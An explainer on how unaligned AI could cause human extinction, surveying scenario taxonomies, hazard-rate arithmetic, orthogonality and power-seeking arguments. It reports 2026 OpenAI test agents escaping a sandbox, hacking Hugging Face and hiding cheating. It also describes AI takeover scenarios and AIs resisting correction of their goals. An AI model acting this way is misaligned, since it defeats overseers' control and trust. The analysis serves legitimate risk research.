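# How unaligned AI could cause human extinction: the scenarios in the literature and the economics of the risk

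## What does "extinction from unaligned AI" mean?

The hypothesis of extinction from unaligned AI is that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves, that the goals of those systems will conflict with human survival, and that every human being will die as a result. Philosophers and computer scientists have written most of the work on how this could happen. Economists, who came to the subject later, treat extinction as a risk of death that everyone shares at once and weigh it against the income and health that AI might bring. Both groups rely on a few terms whose meanings vary from author to author.

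*Transformative AI* is AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can, so that employers could automate all human labour. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks, including scientific creativity, strategic planning and social skill. Economists mostly need the idea of transformative AI, because it directly affects wages and output. Scenarios in which AI overpowers humanity usually assume superintelligence, because outwitting every government would take more than outperforming people at their jobs.

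The AI systems of late 2026 fit neither definition. They do work as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision. Between May and July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tested the capabilities of such agents inside a sealed software environment. Some of them found unexpected ways to communicate, coordinated with one another and got onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that existing models posed a low risk. Hubinger was concerned instead that AI could soon be able to improve itself.

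An AI is *misaligned*, or unaligned, when its goals conflict with human survival or flourishing. An AI can be misaligned without being hostile, for example if it pursues a harmless-sounding aim in a way that uses up what people need to live. An *AI takeover* happens when AI systems gain control over the most important decisions and humans cannot take it back. The AI might then kill humans, keep them or ignore them, so a takeover does not necessarily mean extinction.

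### Where the idea comes from

The worry that machines will take over from humans is older than the electronic computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to replace humans as the planet's dominant agents and wanted people to destroy the machines first. In 1951, the computing pioneer Alan Turing also expected machines to take control at some stage.

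Later writers built on an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

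Good's opening sentence makes human survival depend on building the machine early, so he did not mean this chiefly as a warning. Someone had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good proposed valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He granted that the value could be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

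In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines differ from bombs because they can copy themselves. He asked whether technology might end in human extinction. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included AI in a general theory of such risks. He ranked ways intelligent life could end suddenly, roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that our world is a computer simulation that somebody shuts down.

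The jurist and economist Richard Posner raised a similar concern in his book *Catastrophe* (2004), where he feared that robots might have as little regard for people as people have for chimpanzees. He seems to have known almost none of the earlier work, according to *Richard Posner on AI Dangers*, a short commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His book also argued for cost-benefit analysis of catastrophes, but Parson's review of it, *The Big One* (2007), lists its four subjects as asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism, not AI.

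Posner pictured machines that become self-aware and tire of taking orders from a less intelligent species. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a danger that doesn't depend on rebellion. The AI in Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, neither hates nor loves people, but they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Yudkowsky also mocked the assumption that a superintelligence will do something because it can, an error now known as the *giant cheesecake fallacy*. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Anyone who predicts extinction likewise has to explain why an AI would cause it, as well as how it could.

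Bostrom gathered the arguments in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Brundage (2015) reviewed it for the journal *Futures* and judged it much clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier literature.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* brought the subject to the front pages on 30 May 2023. Its signers declared in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported that day, in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

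The Center, a nonprofit, wanted to make it easier to voice the concern in public. The sentence gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, which probably helped the Center collect signatures. Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, responded that scientists should work on the known harms of AI rather than speculative ones. Others pointed out that some signers were still funding the research they warned about.

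### Extinction, disempowerment and existential catastrophe

*Extinction* is the death of all humans, with none born afterwards. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to solve it, killing everyone.

*Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. Joy quotes a description of it by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines' decisions bring better results, until no human can understand the decisions that keep society running. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but reluctantly saw some merit in the passage.

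*Existential catastrophe* is the broadest of these terms. It covers extinction and any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so permanent disempowerment normally counts. A worldwide totalitarian regime would also count if it used AI for surveillance and indoctrination to make itself impossible to overthrow, even though billions of people might live under it and humans would still be in charge.

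Bostrom arrived at the category of existential risk by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He calls a world war with conventional weapons global but "endurable". An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This wording is odd because an AI that killed everyone would itself be intelligent and would have originated on Earth.

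Whether the death of all humans counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on what one thinks of the machines that remain. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy discusses, expected robots to succeed humanity as a superior species. Good, in a 1970 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, thought that a society of machines without consciousness would be pointless because nobody would be there to take an interest in it. Bostrom classified a superintelligence that kills everyone under extinction. If the definition covers the potential of *humanity*, human extinction is always an existential catastrophe, whatever one thinks of the machines.

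Mixing up these outcomes makes comparisons between papers misleading. Suppose two researchers both believe there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a further 15% chance that people survive without control of their future. One publishes a risk of 5%, meaning extinction, and the other publishes 20%, meaning existential catastrophe. A reader comparing the papers will see a fourfold disagreement, even though the researchers agree on the probability of each outcome.

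In 2000, Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk of human extinction from all causes at 30% or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance of making it through". Joy remarked that neither figure included the many horrid outcomes short of extinction.

People still use these terms inconsistently. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director Dan Hendrycks lists "disempowerment" with misinformation among the immediate risks of AI, separate from threats to human existence, so he can hardly have meant a permanent loss of control over the future. Anthropic, in the prospectus for its share sale in September 2026, acknowledged "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The same month, Hubinger talked about AI systems that "kill all humans", the only one of the three quoted phrases that refers specifically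 to extinction.

Whether the outcome is extinction or disempowerment matters even more in an economic model. Extinction ends consumption and all the welfare that depends on it, while disempowered people might go on consuming. If an AI took over and kept its subjects rich, healthy and powerless, the takeover would count as an improvement in a model that included only consumption.

### Misaligned AI, misuse and accidents

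AI could also contribute to human extinction through misuse or accident. In *misuse*, the AI does what a person with a murderous goal asks, such as helping a terrorist design a virus that spreads easily and kills nearly everyone it infects. In an *accident*, nobody aims at anything harmful but something breaks, as when faulty software mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles and a nuclear exchange follows. A misaligned AI may have no such fault, and the danger comes from the goal it competently pursues.

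Different dangers require different precautions. Keeping powerful AI systems away from terrorists does not change the systems' goals, and an AI that perfectly obeys its users will also obey a terrorist who uses it.

The borders are not sharp, though. Bostrom describes the badly programmed superintelligence as a mistake by its makers, and Posner put AI in a class of "scientific accidents" with particle accelerators and nanotechnology. From the makers' point of view, almost any misaligned AI is an accident, but unlike a broken reactor, it can make plans after the failure. Bostrom saw a similar blurring in nanotechnology, where engineers could in principle make a fatal accident extremely improbable, but states that wanted weapons might put the technology to military use and accept the danger.

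OpenAI's test agents of 2026 are another mixed case. Ordinary human error was partly to blame, because the company set some tasks that nobody could have completed without cheating. But some of the agents cheated and tried to hide it, which a faulty component would not do.

The *Statement on AI Risk* did not require its signers to choose among these causes, so someone who feared only engineered plagues could have signed it sincerely.

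### Risk per year

Economic models often describe a danger by its *hazard rate*: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Call the rate *h* and suppose that it stays constant. Humanity gets through any short stretch of time *dt* with probability 1 − *h·dt*. Multiplying these probabilities together over *T* years gives a survival chance of exp(−*hT*), and so

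probability of catastrophe within *T* years = 1 − exp(−*hT*).

At a hazard rate of 1% a year for 40 years, *hT* is 0.4 and exp(−0.4) is about 0.67, so the probability of catastrophe is about 33%. This is lower than the 40% given by adding up 1% for each year, because a catastrophe can only happen in year 30 if the world has survived the first 29 years. If the hazard rate changes over time, the total hazard accumulated over the period, ∫*h*(*t*)*dt*, replaces *hT*.

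An extinction risk of 1% a year is more than 140 times the natural risk, which researchers put below 1 in 14,000 a year based on humanity's survival over at least 200,000 years.

The formula can also convert a total probability into an annual rate, which helps when comparing estimates that cover different periods. Leslie's 30% covered the next five centuries. Spread evenly, that is a hazard rate of about 0.07% a year, a fourteenth of the rate in the example, although the total probabilities, 30% and 33%, are similar.

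If the hazard stays constant forever, catastrophe is certain eventually. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the accumulated hazard finite. The formula doesn't fit a single gamble well, such as switching on the first superintelligence, where the whole risk falls on one day. That gamble could also carry a 33% chance of killing everyone. But if it went wrong, people would die at once, while most people living under a 1% hazard would live for decades before a catastrophe, if one happened at all.

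## How does the literature classify the scenarios?

Published scenarios of AI extinction include drone wars, engineered plagues, mass starvation in an economy run by machines, and AI systems that use people as raw material. Several researchers have classified these scenarios, but their categories don't match because some sort by who meant to do harm, some by what went wrong, and others by how quickly extinction happens or by what could have prevented it.

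### Who meant to kill?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote for people who hear that AI could end humanity and ask "But how?". They cover *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, and sort every case by intent. Did anyone intend to kill? If so, did the intent lie with a state, another institution, individuals or the AI itself? The answers give five categories, with a story for each:

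1. Nobody intends to kill. People starve as a machine economy takes over the farmland.
2. States intend to kill. Drone fleets guard borders under rigid rules, and their counterattacks grow into a global war.
3. Institutions intend to kill. A robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain with it. The bargaining fails.
4. Individuals intend to kill. Terrorists and their AI systems rehearse the murder of everyone in simulated worlds until the plan works.
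5. An AI intends to kill. A social media AI bribes an employee of another company to steal a more general system, and together the two AIs take over. Once they no longer need people, they harvest them for materials and fuel.

A scenario that fits several categories goes into the one listed first. A scenario counts as intentional even if the intent was to kill only some people, as long as nearly everyone dies as a result, just as the law can treat all the deaths from one deliberate murder as murder.

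Because the AI category comes last, it includes only scenarios in which no human intended to kill. A scenario in which a general and an AI both intended to kill goes under states. Counting scenarios by category therefore understates how often an AI intended to kill.

In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had earlier drawn a different tree. It sorts every kind of AI harm to a whole society, whether or not it causes extinction, by who is accountable and what they expected. They borrowed the method from safety engineers, who draw trees of possible failures in which every fork covers all the possibilities. The first fork is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If no such group exists, the harm comes from *diffusion of responsibility*. If one does, the harm may be bigger than its creators expected,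 worse than they expected, or something they foresaw and ignored. When the creators intend harm, Critch and Russell call it state weaponisation if they work for a government, and otherwise criminal weaponisation.

Critch and Russell think a classification of harms has to reveal new risks or suggest remedies. Covering every harm isn't enough, they point out, because sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would do that too. Their own scheme draws attention to harms for which nobody in particular is responsible. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes.

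### What went wrong?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort by the source of the danger:

- *malicious use*, where people set out to do harm with AI;
- an *AI race*, where competition pushes companies or countries into deploying unsafe systems;
- *organisational risks*, meaning accidents at the organisations that build and run AI;
- *rogue AIs*, which pursue goals of their own and escape control.

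These sources of risk can combine in one catastrophe. In one example from the literature, a company racing its competitors saves money on security, somebody leaks its AI system, and a person who plans to commit murder gets hold of it. Removing any one of these sources might have prevented the resulting deaths, so it would be pointless to single one out as the real cause.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, start from almost the same list: autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. They call their work a failure-mode analysis, though they don't assign the scores for likelihood and detectability that engineers would use. They add the steps that must follow the initial failure to produce a catastrophe for civilisation: it must have serious effects in the real world, the effects must spread, and attempts to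 intervene must fail. The catastrophe becomes existential only if survival or recovery also fails. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

They also put the last step into a formula. Let *C* be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity, having suffered *C*, still avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. Then

P(existential catastrophe) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(existential catastrophe without *C*).

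Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, but if *C* had a 20% chance of happening and humanity had a 95% chance of coming through it, this route would add only 1 percentage point to the risk. The final term covers outcomes such as a slow and permanent loss of control without any disaster. The formula is useful for checking other people's scenarios, because many of them describe *C* in detail and hardly mention *Q*.

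### A war that nobody wanted

Suppose two rival states hand control of their drone fleets to AI because human commanders have become too slow. Each government programs its fleet to retaliate if the enemy crosses a certain line. A faulty sensor then reports a crossing. The counterattack provokes a bigger one, other countries' fleets join in, and the fighting goes on until everyone is dead. Neither government wanted the war, and every drone worked as programmed.

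Critch and Tsimerman would classify this as intentional killing by states. The governments intended their drones to kill, though only the enemy and only in retaliation, and this is enough under the rule about partial intent. Critch and Tsimerman's own story for that category is nearly identical and even includes the automated "red lines".

Hendrycks and colleagues classify a war started by a faulty sensor under the AI race. They call it a *flash war*, by analogy with the flash crash, and blame the pressures on both sides. A leader who expects a 99% chance of losing a war without a dangerous weapon might accept a 10% chance of human extinction to get that weapon. The faulty sensor hardly matters in this account, because some accident was likely to set off such weapons once they were in place.

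Critch and Russell's taxonomy has two possible places for escalating drone wars. They discuss these wars under state weaponisation, but a reader who starts at the top of their decision tree will classify them under diffusion of responsibility, alongside the flash crash, because two hostile governments are not a unified group.

The same war thus counts as deliberate killing if one looks at the decision to build weapons that kill, as a product of competition if one looks at the rivalry that led to that decision, or as something for which nobody is clearly responsible if one looks at how the two fleets interacted once they were running. Someone who focuses on the governments' intent will probably favor deterrence and arms treaties, while someone who focuses on the interaction will want a way to test how rival systems respond to each other.

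Other researchers have also had trouble classifying the risks. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks, classifies each by who causes it and whether they do so on purpose. In its category for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 68% of the entries are intentional acts by humans. The entries on risks from several AI systems interacting are more divided. Of these, 32% are unintentional acts by AI, 23% are intentional acts by AI, and the rest are spread across six other combinations of cause and intent.

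### Sudden or gradual?

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) classifies scenarios by the path to catastrophe. A risk is *decisive* if an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a misaligned superintelligence that seizes the world's resources to make paperclips. A risk is *accumulative* if smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

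Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Years of AI-made disinformation, surveillance, job losses and insecure household devices have left people poor and distrustful. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered, but in this one markets crash, riots break out, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

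The two kinds differ in three ways: whether the harm starts with one superintelligence or many ordinary systems, whether the effects reach everything or spread through particular sectors, and whether the damage comes at once or builds up. These features don't always occur together. The drone war is abrupt, like a decisive scenario, but it involves many systems, no superintelligence and years of growing tension. A better classification would treat speed and the number of systems separately.

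Nuclear weapons are also a confusing example, because they have been used to illustrate both accumulative and decisive risks. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, whereas the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk and financial crises as the model of an accumulative one. Both nuclear examples are reasonable, because arsenals grow slowly and a nuclear war would be quick.

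Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That explains how a collapse could become global, but not why nobody would survive it, since people live in many different places and some depend much less than others on power grids and banks. The accumulative story is therefore more convincing as a route to lasting collapse than to extinction, unless the trigger can kill everyone, such as an engineered virus released when no government is able to respond.

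### Ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, classify the ways humanity could survive rather than the ways it could go extinct. They start from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful, and that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these steps must have failed, and they see four main ways that could happen.

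- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment*: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Each is a layer of protection, and humanity is lost only if all four fail. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the chances that each layer works, given that the ones before it have failed, then

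P(doom) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄).

If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk of doom is 6.25%. At 10% each, the risk is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Moderate disagreements about each layer therefore produce a very large disagreement about the total risk. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimistic figures are unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more. Besides extinction, their definition of "doom" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so the chance of extinction alone would be lower.

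The scheme deliberately leaves open how AI would destroy humanity, so someone who finds every particular disaster far-fetched still has to say which layer will prevent extinction. It also implies that safety work could make a ban on dangerous research less likely by preventing a serious accident that would have persuaded governments to impose one. Cappelen and colleagues want researchers to plan how to use an accident to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

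Vredenburgh objects that the model assumes decisive risk. A technical plateau would rule out a single overwhelming AI, but thousands of weaker systems could keep making banks, governments and armies more fragile. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that they use "technical plateau" to mean that AI is too weak to destroy humanity by any route. But then *s*₁ must be smaller than it first appears, because stalled progress alone would not be enough for the layer to work.

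### Are the five categories exhaustive?

Critch and Tsimerman call their five categories exhaustive. They are right about killings, because either somebody intended to kill or nobody did, and any intent must belong to a person, a group of people or a machine. But this reasoning doesn't cover extinction that happens without killing.

Humans would also go extinct if they stopped having children. Critch and Tsimerman leave out infertility and falling birth rates because killing is more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a mistake. To include these cases, the tree's opening question would have to be whether anyone intended to kill people or stop them from having children. If the cases were simply added to the category in which nobody intends to kill, that category would include an AI that secretly sterilised everyone, even though it intended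 to end the species.

The categories are also too wide. They include the killing of *almost* all humans, so a scenario can fit one of them without ending in extinction. If one person in a thousand survived, about eight million people would be left. The stories about states and institutions both end with some people still alive, and neither describes what would happen to them. Blocking all five routes is necessary for human survival, as Critch and Tsimerman note, but wouldn't guarantee it.

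Deciding what a machine intends is also difficult. Critch and Tsimerman count the deaths as intentional when the AI rulers harvest people for materials, but as unintentional when machines cover farmland with solar panels and people starve, even though the machines in that second story also kill violent protesters as pests. In both cases the machines could foresee the deaths and went ahead. Bostrom's AI that turns the solar system into a computer has no wish to kill anyone either, but it would know that people were in the way. It counts as an intentional killer only if foreseeing deaths is the same as intending them, and Critch and Tsimerman don't settle that.

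### Which categories count as misaligned AI?

Only some parts of each classification scheme concern misaligned AI in the strict sense, where the harmful goal is the AI's own and not a user's.

| Scheme | Misaligned AI in the strict sense | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Critch and Tsimerman | Killing intended by an AI; some cases where nobody intends to kill | Killing intended by states, institutions or individuals |
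| Critch and Russell | No separate category; mostly harms that are diffuse, unexpected or ignored | Criminal and state weaponisation |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rogue AIs | Malicious use, AI race, organisational risks |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Autonomous misalignment | Harmful use, organisational failure, competitive deployment |
| Kasirzadeh | Decisive risk from a superintelligence | Most accumulative risk |
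| Cappelen and colleagues | Failure of alignment, followed by failure of oversight | Misuse of powerful AI, which can get through the same layers |

Some cases count as both malicious use and misalignment. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents as malicious use. But if someone builds an AI to destroy humanity and can't call it back, the AI is also misaligned with nearly everyone, even though it does what its maker wanted.

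The drone fleets in the unwanted war followed their orders, so they were not misaligned. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an arms race still makes misalignment more dangerous, because an AI that escaped control would find powerful automated weapons already built.

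## Why would an AI's goals conflict with human survival?

The usual argument for expecting a conflict has four steps:

1. An AI can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including one that gives no weight to human life (the *orthogonality thesis*).
2. Whatever its goal, an AI will usually do better if it stays in operation and gains resources (*instrumental convergence*).
3. Developers don't know how to give an AI exactly the goals they want it to have.
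4. A powerful AI will therefore probably have goals that people don't share, and it will pursue them by taking things that people need to live.

The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses come from Bostrom (2012). Both rely on a distinction between *final* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and *instrumental* goals, which it pursues as a means to something else.

### Does intelligence bring good values?

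"Intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. Having this skill doesn't make an agent want to help people rather than make paperclips or, in an example from *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024), reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. People may find this hard to imagine because the most intelligent minds they know belong to a social species. Humans feel loyalty to their group, resent free-riders and worry about their reputation, but Bostrom argued that an artificial mind need not care about any of this.

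The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an intelligent machine could have. A company that trains an AI to keep accounts is more likely to get one whose goal is to keep accounts than one whose goal is to make the Earth a tetrahedron. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk defend the modest claim about what is possible but then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem too likely. That is a fair criticism of any argument that infers catastrophe from orthogonality alone. The thesis removes only one reason for optimism, the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it.

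Müller and Cannon (2021) object that the argument for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about *general* intelligence, the broad kind that humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the narrower skill of finding means to a given end. If so, the two claims don't combine into a valid argument, and an AI with the general intelligence to outwit humanity could also question whether a goal such as making paperclips is worth pursuing.

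One reply is that an AI could question a goal without giving it up. It might understand every moral argument against making more paperclips and still judge the matter only by the number of paperclips. It might also escape control without reflecting on its goals. Chess programs beat the best human players without evaluating whether chess matters, and a system with a similar advantage in hacking, persuasion and planning could be just as hard to stop. The objection therefore also depends on the premise that understanding moral reasons tends to make an agent act on them, which philosophers dispute even for humans. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

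### Why would different goals lead to the same behaviour?

Bostrom thought that agents with very different final goals would all tend to seek survival, more resources, better technology and greater intelligence, and would try to keep their final goals unchanged. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of π will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off, nobody gives it a different goal, and it has more computers. People could interfere with any of this, and they occupy land and consume energy that the AI could use. Later writers often sum up these instrumental goals as *power*.

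Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate power being useful to agents with agents pursuing it. It is fairly easy to show that power would be useful for many different goals, but harder to show that agents will pursue it, because they usually care about other things too. Thorstad could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

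An argument for catastrophe depends on the even stronger claim that AIs will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen and colleagues have some sympathy for this line of criticism. They note that states seek power but don't necessarily obliterate all their competitors, since a state may care at least a little about the people in rival states.

Some people answer that humans hold back from seeking power because doing so has serious drawbacks, and that a superintelligence could gain power with few of them. Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says there would be few is assuming something about what the AI wants. This is only partly right, because the chance that an attempt to gain power fails depends on the AI's abilities as well as its desires, and a more capable AI would fail less often.

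Researchers also disagree about whether an AI would protect its final goals. Gallow finds that it probably would in many simple decisions, because a future self with different goals would make choices that its present self likes less. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for safety because an AI that protected its goals would resist when its developers tried to correct a mistake in them.

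### What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Most power-seeking theorems build on a model that Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A *reward function* lists what every state is worth to the agent, so it represents the agent's goal. The agent is *optimal*: it always follows the path with the highest total reward, counting each later step for less by a factor β. Its power in a state *s* measures how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

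power(*s*) = ((1 − β)/β) × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does next. The fraction at the front converts the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single random number. An agent in a room with two states can pick the better one and stay there, so its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers.

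The theorems also define the sense in which "most" goals favour power. Suppose an agent cares only about the long run and can end up in shutdown or in either of the room's two states, and these three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the agent should avoid it in the other four. If there were a thousand other states where the agent could stay, shutdown would be best in only about one order in a thousand.

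Turner and colleagues prove that if one option leads to every kind of future that another does, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first option as the second. The proof requires certain symmetries in the environment, which often exist where an agent can shut down or die. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it better to stay alive, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

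The theorems assume an agent that always acts optimally and can see the full state of its environment. Trained AI systems are rarely optimal, and in most real tasks they can observe only some of the relevant facts. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say that they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else, which is the claim most relevant to extinction.

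### Are an AI's goals anything like random?

Counting reshuffled goals would be a good guide to how AI systems behave if they got their goals at random. Thorstad asks us to imagine someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the list makes criminal reshufflings outnumber decent ones, but the original person is no more likely to commit crimes, because their values came from upbringing and moral learning rather than chance. The same may be true of an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training.

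Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland were large enough, the theorems would imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that would work on a real AI, there is an easy way to make AI safe. If a real AI would instead treat all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, and we shouldn't worry much that shutdown is only one state either.

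Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires are random, and still finds little reason to expect catastrophe. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options. With more options, biases appear towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the AI's desires unchanged, or allow more choices later.

The last bias arises because later options are more likely to include the one an agent prefers. Suppose an agent can take today's prize or wait and choose one of nine others, and knows what they all are. If it values them at random, there is a 90% chance that it prefers one of the later prizes, so it will probably wait. But this bias doesn't always favour survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal,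 the bias makes it more likely to play roulette. It also isn't obvious that killing everyone would leave an AI with more choices, since dealing with other agents creates many decisions.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism. He measures power by the range of *lotteries* an agent can choose from, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does, and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it, because the agent may prefer one of the extra lotteries and can ignore them if it doesn't. Staying alive usually puts an agent in such a position, since it could do nothing and get the same results as if it were dead.

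But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict all of them for agents with unknown goals. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and can choose between two kinds of influence. A *veto* lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A *boost* lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leaves the others with a sixth each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the veto, which is certain to prevent that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives that outcome a chance of a half instead of a third.

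The prediction that an AI will seek power is more reliable when the AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. With that much power, it could bring about almost any outcome, so almost any goal would give it a reason to try, unless trying would set back its goals too much or it is already very likely to achieve them. The prediction would be much weaker in a world of many competing AIs, none of which could hope for such power.

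Power over the world need not come at other people's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends who would each accept any pizza toppings another chose all have absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. Whether AI and humanity would have to compete depends on the AI's goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that those would be random.

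### How can training produce the wrong goals?

Developers train AI systems to behave usefully, so the resulting goals are not random, but training can reward only what developers can specify and measure. It can therefore reward the wrong behaviour, a problem called *reward mis-specification*. In one case that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded a simulated agent for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Training can also go wrong through *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Another simulated agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it in a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

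*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an AI's objective leaves out something people care about. Suppose a community has 100 units of resources to divide between food and clean water. Neither is much use without the other, so the community's welfare is the amount of food multiplied by the amount of water. The AI's only objective is to produce food.

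| Food | Water | AI's score | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

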